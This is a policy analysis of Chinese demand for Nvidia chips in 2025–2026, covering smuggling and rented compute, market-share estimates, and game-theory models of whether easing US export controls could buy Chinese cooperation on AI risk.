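At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Those orders were more than ten times the number Beijing was reportedly planning to admit in July.

In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed another very large order, this time for a weaker product that American rules allow Nvidia to sell to China. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report, says they had asked for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which are designed for powerful desktop computers, at about $11,400 each. Chinese customers together ordered more than six million of the cards.

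Orders like these overstate what companies need. Nvidia expected to make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, and one source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had requested. A company that wants 50,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order has reason to ask for 500,000. The H200 orders may be inflated too. But even a tenth of the RTX PRO 5500 orders would be about 600,000 cards, more than Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026.

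Prices are better evidence of demand than the quantities buyers request, which can be padded. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Expensive memory accounts for some of the increase, but it had raised the prices of Chinese accelerators by only 20 to 50%, so most of the rise in the H200's price probably reflects scarcity and demand for that chip.

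These asking prices come from a single source and don't show how many servers were sold. In a small market, a few desperate buyers can push up the price. The figures are good evidence that some Chinese companies value the H200 far above its official price, but weaker evidence of how many would pay that much.

### How SemiAnalysis estimated smuggling

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) takes the estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The model tracks AI chips from the factories that make them to the data centres that use them. Nanos and colleagues write that for years it has shown many more accelerators leaving the countries that manufacture them than appear in data centres outside China. SemiAnalysis concludes from this surplus and from private sources that the restricted chips ended up in China.

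The estimate leaves out chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, such as the H20, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At one kilowatt each, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million H100s. Huawei's output in 2026 was equal to about 880,000 H100s, although the smuggled chips accumulated over a longer period. If many of the smuggled chips are Blackwells, which do more work for the same electricity, the comparison understates their importance.

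An estimate made by subtraction is sensitive to mistakes in the totals. Nvidia was likely to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 alone. If each needed two kilowatts, they would draw nearly 12 gigawatts, and overlooking 5% of them in warehouses or unreported data centres would create a false surplus of 0.6 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's model is private, so outsiders can't check how well the firm has dealt with this.

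Customs data on servers provide a partial check. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the average server that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost between $350,000 and $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. The average rose sharply in 2026, and the trade was worth at least $11 billion that year.

Grunewald reports that $2.5 billion of AI servers shipped to a company in Bangkok would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. At the same ratio, $11 billion of servers would need about 440 megawatts, under a third of SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt total. Shipments from earlier years and chips re-exported from the United States would add to this. Nanos and colleagues believe these re-exports are the largest source. The public figures therefore support a flow of hundreds of megawatts a year, but the full 1.5 gigawatts still depends on the private model.

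Criminal cases and company audits show some of how the trade works, though many details are disputed. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Washington blacklisted in November, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and at first found only about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Chinese financing documents describe a different route, in which a subsidiary of an online liquor seller sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them to the AI developer Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

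The Chinese government may be tolerating chip smuggling. A private company can hide a few servers, but hundreds of megawatts of them need substations, buildings and a great deal of electricity from state-owned grid companies. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, Chinese officials have either failed to notice very large data centres or decided to leave them alone. The second explanation is more plausible, and it would mean that Beijing is happy for companies to use Nvidia's chips as long as it doesn't have to approve the purchases.

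### Renting abroad

China's import restrictions don't apply to chips that stay in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American law generally allowed this until the rule of November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. Most of the rest must be Chinese accelerators and legally bought Nvidia chips, so American designs probably still provide more than half of the total.

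It is odd for Beijing to tolerate renting if it fears dependence above all. Patel and colleagues point out that renting exposes a Chinese lab to a sudden cut-off, lets the United States observe what the lab is doing, and sends the profits to American companies.

There are two likely explanations. Renting leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, because nobody builds data centres in China around the rented chips. It also gives China's best developers access to newer accelerators than they can legally import, without officials having to endorse them. Both explanations, along with Beijing's complaint about the November rule, suggest that Beijing wants the compute and objects mainly to building its own infrastructure around American hardware.

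Patel and colleagues also think remote access makes China slightly less motivated to use domestic accelerators. If so, the November rule should help Huawei.

### Why the market shares disagree

Published estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 range from 8% to 34%, in large part because they count different things.

The most concrete figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC counted data-centre accelerators shipped between January and June. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. These figures imply a total of about two million. The five Chinese suppliers that TechNode names had a combined share of 47%, and the remaining 19% was split between smaller Chinese firms and foreign ones such as AMD. The total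 Chinese share was therefore between 47% and 66%, which is consistent with the figure of more than half that Li reported in July.

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers will have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, Chinese chip companies 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves 23%, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). The investment research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to reach about 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

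| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, in TechNode | First half of 2026 | Data-centre accelerators shipped | 34% | 28% | 47–66% |
| TrendForce, in Deng | Forecast for 2026 | AI server market | At most 21% (all foreign suppliers) | – | 79% |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | Forecast for 2026 | AI chip market | About 8% | About 50% | – |
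| Li | July 2026 | AI chip market | – | – | More than 50% |
| Huawei, in ServerNews | September 2026 | Huawei's own data on sales | Below Huawei | Above Nvidia | – |

IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips is surprising, because hardly any H200s had reached China by July and Beijing had told companies to avoid the H20. Most of them must have been other products, possibly cards similar to the RTX PRO 5500, older stock or chips bought through intermediaries. Bernstein may have left such products out, which would also fit Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the data-centre AI chip market had fallen from almost all of it to effectively nothing.

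Xu's claim that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China and IDC's figures could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Xu spoke in September, and IDC's count stopped in June. If Huawei makes 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, and ships them all that year, it would ship about 930,000 in the second half, well above Nvidia's 678,000 in the first. Huawei may also be comparing revenue, or leaving out Nvidia chips that entered China unofficially. Xu acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

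None of these estimates measures how much computing power China gets from each supplier. Counting units gives a Cambricon chip the same weight as an H200, which is four times as fast. The estimates also cover only a single year's sales and leave out chips rented abroad. Chinese companies can therefore buy most of their new accelerators from Chinese suppliers and still depend on American chips for most of their compute, especially for training.

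Market shares are also poor evidence of what buyers prefer. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. In a shortage, companies buy whatever they can get, so the shares mostly reflect what each government allows and how much each factory can make.

### What an offer of chips is worth to Beijing

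Official imports of any American chip can't exceed what Washington allows, what Beijing allows or what companies want to buy:

imports = the smallest of (American limit, Chinese limit, orders)

In 2026, the United States allowed sales of up to a million H200s to China, Beijing allowed fewer than 200,000, and orders exceeded two million. Raising the American limit would not have increased sales because the Chinese limit was lower, so an offer of more H200s had almost no value to the Chinese government, even though ByteDance would have liked them. Threatening to withdraw permission gave Washington slightly more leverage, since China would have lost the chips Beijing wanted for training.

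Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips can change. It let in some H200s once it accepted that Chinese chips couldn't fill the gap in training, which suggests that companies can get exceptions when their needs match the government's AI ambitions. The November rule could strengthen their case for exceptions by cutting off some of the chips they rent.

US export controls still matter for Blackwell chips, rented compute, memory and chipmaking machines. Beijing wants memory and chipmaking machines most, because they help Chinese companies make their own accelerators. Rented compute doesn't threaten Huawei's home market, but it leaves China exposed to a sudden cut-off. Beijing would probably let a few leading developers buy Blackwell chips and restrict them for everyone else.

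The benefits and drawbacks of a deal on AI risk would also be spread unevenly within China. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would get the chips but would have to accept limits on what they could train. The government would have to justify renewed dependence on a supplier that has cut China off before. Chips could make an agreement easier for the companies to accept. To persuade the government, Washington would probably have to offer memory or machines, which it least wants to sell, or restraint by American developers.

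## Whether a chips deal must come early or not at all

If China will soon make enough good accelerators for itself, the United States may have only a few years in which to trade relief from the chip controls for Chinese cooperation on AI risk. The argument for an early deal has four premises:

1. China now values relief more than it would lose by cooperating.
2. The value of relief is falling, and within a few years it will be less than the cost of cooperating.
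3. After that, China will have no other good reason to cooperate.
4. China would keep an early agreement even once it no longer needed American chips.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a deal must come early or not at all. But a lasting agreement also requires premise 4, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because the sooner China stops needing American chips, the sooner it can abandon the promises it made to get them.

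Much also depends on what China would be agreeing to, since reporting AI incidents would cost it far less than slowing down.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose relief is worth 100 to China this year and loses 30% of its value each year as Chinese factories expand, and that China would give up 45 by cooperating. China gains from a deal as long as relief is worth more than 45, so a deal is possible this year and in the next two years, but not after that.

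| Year | Relief certain to last | Relief with a 50% chance of lasting | Relief certain to last, with compute gaining 50% in value each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 35 | 105 |
| 2 | 49 | 25 | 110 |
| 3 | 34 | 17 | 116 |

If China thinks relief from chip controls has only a 50% chance of lasting, it will value the offer at half what lasting relief would be worth, and a deal is possible only in year 0.

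Progress in AI could remove the deadline for a deal. If better models make each unit of compute worth 50% more every year, the value of relief from the controls rises by about 5% a year (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05) instead of falling by 30%.

But the same progress would probably mean that China loses more by slowing down. If that loss also grew by 50% a year, it would rise from 45 to 68, 101 and then 152, and it would overtake the value of relief in year 3, just as it does when AI doesn't improve. The deadline disappears only for cooperation where the loss doesn't grow with the value of AI, such as exchanging methods for testing models.

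When the cost of cooperation is constant, the time left for a deal is

years left = ln(p × V ÷ C) ÷ −ln(1 − d)

Here V is the value of relief today, C is the cost of cooperation, p is the probability China assigns to relief lasting, and d is the share of relief's value lost each year. With the numbers above, the United States has 2.2 years to make a deal if China is certain that relief will last, and about three and a half months if China puts the chance at 50%. In the second case, holding back China's chipmakers so that relief lost only 20% of its value a year would add two months, while convincing China that relief was certain to last would add almost two years.

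### Whether both sides would gain from a deal now

Premise 1 is probably false for an offer of more H200s, since Beijing was already rejecting them in 2026. The premise is more plausible for rented compute. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If American enforcement stopped both, restoring them would increase China's remaining advanced compute by up to two-thirds.

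Neither the US nor the Chinese government knows how much the other would give up for a chips deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how this kind of uncertainty can prevent an agreement. War is destructive, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They sometimes fail partly because each has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria, partly because it underestimated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct this mistake by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

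The chip controls, like a war, hurt both sides, and China, like a country facing war, has trouble proving how strong its position is. It has reason to say it can do without American chips whether or not that is true. Better proof, such as its factories' yields and the names of its memory suppliers, would show Washington what to restrict next.

American officials may be misjudging China's position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while it built up its own chips. He also said China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes this will see little reason to hurry a deal, but Beijing's own limits explain most of the lack of sales.

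A deal also has to benefit the United States. Suppose full relief is worth 100 to China but would lose the United States 80 in advantage, and China's cooperation is worth only 60 to Washington. Washington would then be worse off granting full relief in year 0. If the US loss also fell by 30% a year, it would be 56 in year 1, and waiting would make a deal possible. Washington could also offer 60% of the relief immediately. China would gain 60, more than the 45 it would lose by cooperating, and the United States would lose 48, less than the 60 it would gain. Fearon thought governments could usually divide what they were bargaining over or add side payments, and chips are easier to divide than most things.

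### Different deadlines for different controls

Premise 2 is weakest for the controls on chipmaking machines, which are likely to keep their value longest. If relief from those controls lost 10% of its value a year instead of 30%, the deadline in the example would be seven and a half years away. But these are also the controls Washington least wants to relax.

According to Rhodium Group, supporters of tighter controls also think time is limited, but they want to use the months before AI can build its own successors to hold China back. If they are right, easing the controls would be worth most to China when it would be most dangerous for the United States.

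### Why each side might break the deal

Even two governments that understood each other perfectly might fail to reach a deal, because one of them would have reason to break it later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He argues that a declining country may start a war it knows will be costly, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger. The rival might sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

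Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out when this leads to conflict. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), he shows that bargaining breaks down when the balance of power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In a simple version, two countries dispute a territory, and a war would destroy a fraction d of its value. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining country fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than

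d ÷ (1 − d)

If the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, the threshold is 25 percentage points. With a less destructive war, a smaller shift would be enough.

In a chips deal, American leverage declines over time, and the alternative to agreement is tighter controls rather than war. If Washington expects China to become self-sufficient in chips suddenly and then break its promises, it might prefer to restrict China as hard as it can now. But if both governments thought uncontrolled AI was very dangerous, they would have more to lose from a breakdown, and an agreement could survive a larger shift in power.

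The United States takes the greatest risk if it provides all the relief at once. In the example, China would receive something worth 100 and could then save 45 by ending its cooperation. The United States can't recall delivered chips, so it could respond only by stopping future sales. That threat would still deter China in year 1, when further relief is worth 70. By year 3, further relief is worth 34, less than the 45 China would save, so China would gain by breaking the agreement.

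The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar reversal, known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can demand good terms before it invests in a country, because the government needs its money and skills. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. The US government would be in the company's position once it had delivered the chips.

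Chips also make the recipient stronger in later negotiations. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. An American official might likewise accept the loss of some compute but fear what China would demand once it had the chips.

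China has as much reason to doubt the United States. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that when the two leaders met there in November 2026, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Congress could intervene sooner. MacCarthy notes that the Senate version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips, and that leaders of both parties in the House seem to favour such measures. A promise of relief would be harder to reverse if Congress had approved it, but in late 2026 Congress was moving towards tighter controls.

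An early agreement could be worth making even if it eventually collapsed. If China limited its training runs for only two years, the world would still have those two years to make AI safer. Premise 4 is therefore too strong for anyone who expects the most dangerous period to come by about 2028. It matters more if the danger will last for decades, because the US can't use chips to secure Chinese restraint for that long.

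### Paying in instalments

Delivering in smaller batches would limit what each side could gain by cheating. In the example, suppose Washington grants a quarter of the relief each year for four years, and China loses 11.25 a year by cooperating, or 45 in total. The batches would be worth 63 to China in total, so it would gain from the agreement as a whole. But the last batch would be worth only 8.6, less than the 11.25 China would lose that year, so China would do better to leave before year 3.

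Washington could prevent this by making each batch larger than the one before.

| Year | Value of an equal batch (25% of the relief) | Size of a growing batch | Value of a growing batch | Cost of that year's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 12% | 12 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 17% | 12 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 24% | 12 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 35% | 12 | 11.25 |

The growing batches keep China in the agreement for all four years and use up 89% of the relief. A fifth year would take another 50%, more than Washington would have left. Instalments therefore help both sides keep a deal while chips are valuable, but they don't make the chips valuable for longer.

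The theory of war gives some support to small steps. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two countries bargain over land that provides military strength. If each transfer changes the balance only slightly, they never fight. A transfer can lead to war if it produces a sudden jump in power, for example because it includes a mountain pass. In Powell's version, the jump has to be fairly large to cause a war.

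A country can avoid a fight and still get a bad result. In Fearon's model, the country losing land makes one concession after another because fighting would never leave it better off. The United States could likewise keep shipping chips while China did less and less in return, because each shipment might look too small to justify ending the agreement. Washington could reduce this danger by specifying in advance what China must do to receive each batch.

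Rented compute comes closest to giving China a continuous benefit, but the US could cut it off so easily that Beijing would probably also want some chips or memory delivered.

Delivering chips in instalments can't smooth out sudden shifts in power caused by AI itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the race to build AI far more capable than humans. It argues that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war. If one country were about to gain a decisive advantage, the other would have little reason to trust an agreement about next month's delivery.

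### Why China might prefer to wait

In the example, China gains 55 by accepting the deal today, since it receives 100 and gives up 45. If it refuses and Washington offers the same terms a year later, it gains only 25. Waiting makes sense if China sees more than a two-thirds chance that Washington will soon provide the relief for nothing, which would be worth 70.

When China doubts that relief will last, a much smaller chance of getting free relief later is enough to make waiting worthwhile. If relief has a 50% chance of lasting, today's deal is worth only 5 to China. Free relief in a year would be worth 35, so waiting is better if the chance of getting it is more than one in seven.

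In 2025 China had good reason to put the chance higher than that. Washington had approved first the H20 and then the more powerful H200 without asking for limits on Chinese AI, which gave China a reason to wait for a better offer. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) criticized the H200 decision for giving China important technology in return for little, when China didn't want it.

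The November 2026 rule changed these odds. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero, who thinks China needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. If Beijing expects stricter controls, an early deal is more attractive because it could prevent further losses.

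China may also want to wait until its AI developers have caught up, since an agreement to slow down would then no longer hold them in second place. By then, however, China would need American chips less. Beijing may therefore be most willing to accept equal limits after the US has lost the ability to offer chips to help secure them.

### What the two governments traded in 2025 and 2026

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. They reached agreements on export controls and on AI, but there is no public evidence that either government traded one for the other.

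| Meeting | Chips and other export controls | AI | Minerals and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | US suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | No known agreement | China paused mineral restrictions; one-year tariff truce |
| Beijing, May 2026 | US approved sales to Chinese companies as the meeting opened | No specific measure known | Aircraft and farm purchases; boards for trade and investment |
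| Washington, September 2026 | US kept chip controls out of its AI proposal | A channel for reporting incidents, and a dialogue in November | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New US curbs three days earlier; H200 remained the limit | Humans to take part in military decisions that use AI | No tariff deal; China extended its minerals pause five days later |

The clearest trade came at the South Korean meeting. Washington suspended its "affiliates rule", which stopped exporters from supplying blacklisted Chinese companies through unlisted subsidiaries, and Beijing paused its new restrictions on rare earths. The United States had therefore traded an export control, but for minerals. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls the exchange a "freeze-for-freeze". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also lists Chinese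 promises to stop retaliating against American chipmakers and to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

The May 2026 approval of chip sales looks more like a possible offer because of its timing. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had just approved Chinese companies' access to powerful American chips when Trump was in Beijing. But China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists results on Boeing jets, beef, poultry and other trade. Washington may have approved the sales to improve the mood or to help Nvidia. If it wanted restraint on AI in return, neither government has disclosed that.

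The planned agenda for the September talks on AI was narrow. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) lists cyberattacks that use AI, a proposal that the two countries' AI companies share information about threats, and American complaints about distillation. Bessent then proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. That omission is the most direct evidence that Washington was not offering chips in exchange for AI cooperation.

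Six days after Bessent announced the proposal, both governments said they would set up the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They had no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By mid-November the dialogue had begun, but Bessent was still describing the direct channel and an exchange of methods for evaluating models before release as plans (IANS, 2026, *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks*).

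The Shenzhen meeting was a better test of whether China's cooperation depended on chips. The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry had said the rule ran "counter to the consensus" between the two governments. Some American officials feared that Trump would bargain the restrictions away, but IANS notes that their fears don't establish that he meant to. Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy.

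China still agreed to cooperate on AI. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China Money Network reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its own summary, so the published detail comes mainly from the American side. Neither account describes how one country would check the other's compliance.

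China might have accepted these measures partly in the hope of softening the controls later. But it accepted them without receiving any relief and just after losing access to some rented compute, so relief from chip controls was not a condition for this kind of cooperation.

### How China's minerals offset American leverage

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened the chip controls, Beijing retaliated by banning exports to the United States of several critical minerals, including gallium, germanium and antimony. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers refine for some kinds of semiconductor. After the South Korean meeting, Beijing suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. On 24 November it extended the suspension to 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires, according to The Straits Times.

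Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting minerals. This makes an AI agreement harder because Washington is already trading restraint on chips for minerals. Suppose, in the example, that the United States has to give up relief worth 60 to secure its minerals. That leaves only 40 to offer for AI, and China would lose 45 by cooperating, so no deal is possible even in year 0. To get one, Washington would have to offer something else or find other sources of minerals.

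China can also put pressure on the United States without formally ending the truce. A CSIS analysis cited by IANS found that American imports of the restricted rare-earth compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, down from 76.8 tonnes before Beijing's April 2025 restrictions. Some of the decline may come from buyers turning to other suppliers, but American officials have complained about slow shipments.

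China responded mildly to the November rule, however. It threatened countermeasures and then extended the minerals pause. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027. The episode suggests that the United States can tighten a control without immediately losing access to Chinese minerals, which makes a threat to slow Chinese AI somewhat more believable. It doesn't show how China would respond to a ban on servicing its chipmaking machines, which would hurt the country much more.

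China's control of minerals may also lose bargaining value over time, so the deadline for a deal depends on more than how fast chip relief loses value. India, which buys at least 85% of its imported permanent magnets from China, has approved about 73 billion rupees for factories meant to make 6,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year. If the United States and its partners replace Chinese minerals faster than China replaces American chips, Washington's position will improve with time, and it would do better to wait. If China replaces the chips first, the case for an early deal is stronger.

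### Cooperation that doesn't depend on chips

Premise 3 is already false for modest cooperation such as the incident channel. If the cost in the example were 5 instead of 45, the value of relief would exceed it for more than eight years, and China might agree without any relief, as it did in September.

A pacing agreement would require China to give up far more, and neither government was seeking one in late 2026. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if Washington is considering a slowdown, it needs to get serious about ensuring Chinese restraint in return. The American government had therefore not specified what it would offer for Chinese pacing, in chips or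 anything else, and the summits can't show what China would accept.

China's own fear of AI could lead it to accept less in return for cooperating. MacCarthy points to a new report by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which has ties to China's internet regulator. The report assesses the risks of the most capable AI systems in terms close to those that Western researchers use. He thinks China seems ready to seriously address cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control of AI. A report is much weaker evidence than a limit on a Chinese company. But if such concerns lowered the value of the relief China would need in the example from 45 to 20, a deal would be possible through year 4, when relief is worth 24.

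Modest agreements could also prepare the way for a more demanding one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because results there can build trust. In the example, suppose a year of successful exchanges on AI incidents made China 80% confident that relief would last, up from 50%. An offer of relief would then be worth 56 in year 1, compared with 50 in year 0, even though Chinese chipmakers would have advanced in the meantime. Waiting a year would have improved the chance of a deal, but by year 2 the offer would be worth 39, too little to cover the cost of cooperation.

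Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before the truce expires on 10 January. If Washington offered licences for rented compute in exchange for a limit on large Chinese training runs, Beijing's answer would be the first direct evidence of whether China would accept limits on AI to get access to chips. If Washington instead eased the November rule in return for minerals or farm purchases, it would have less to offer for an agreement on AI, and China would have another reason to wait.
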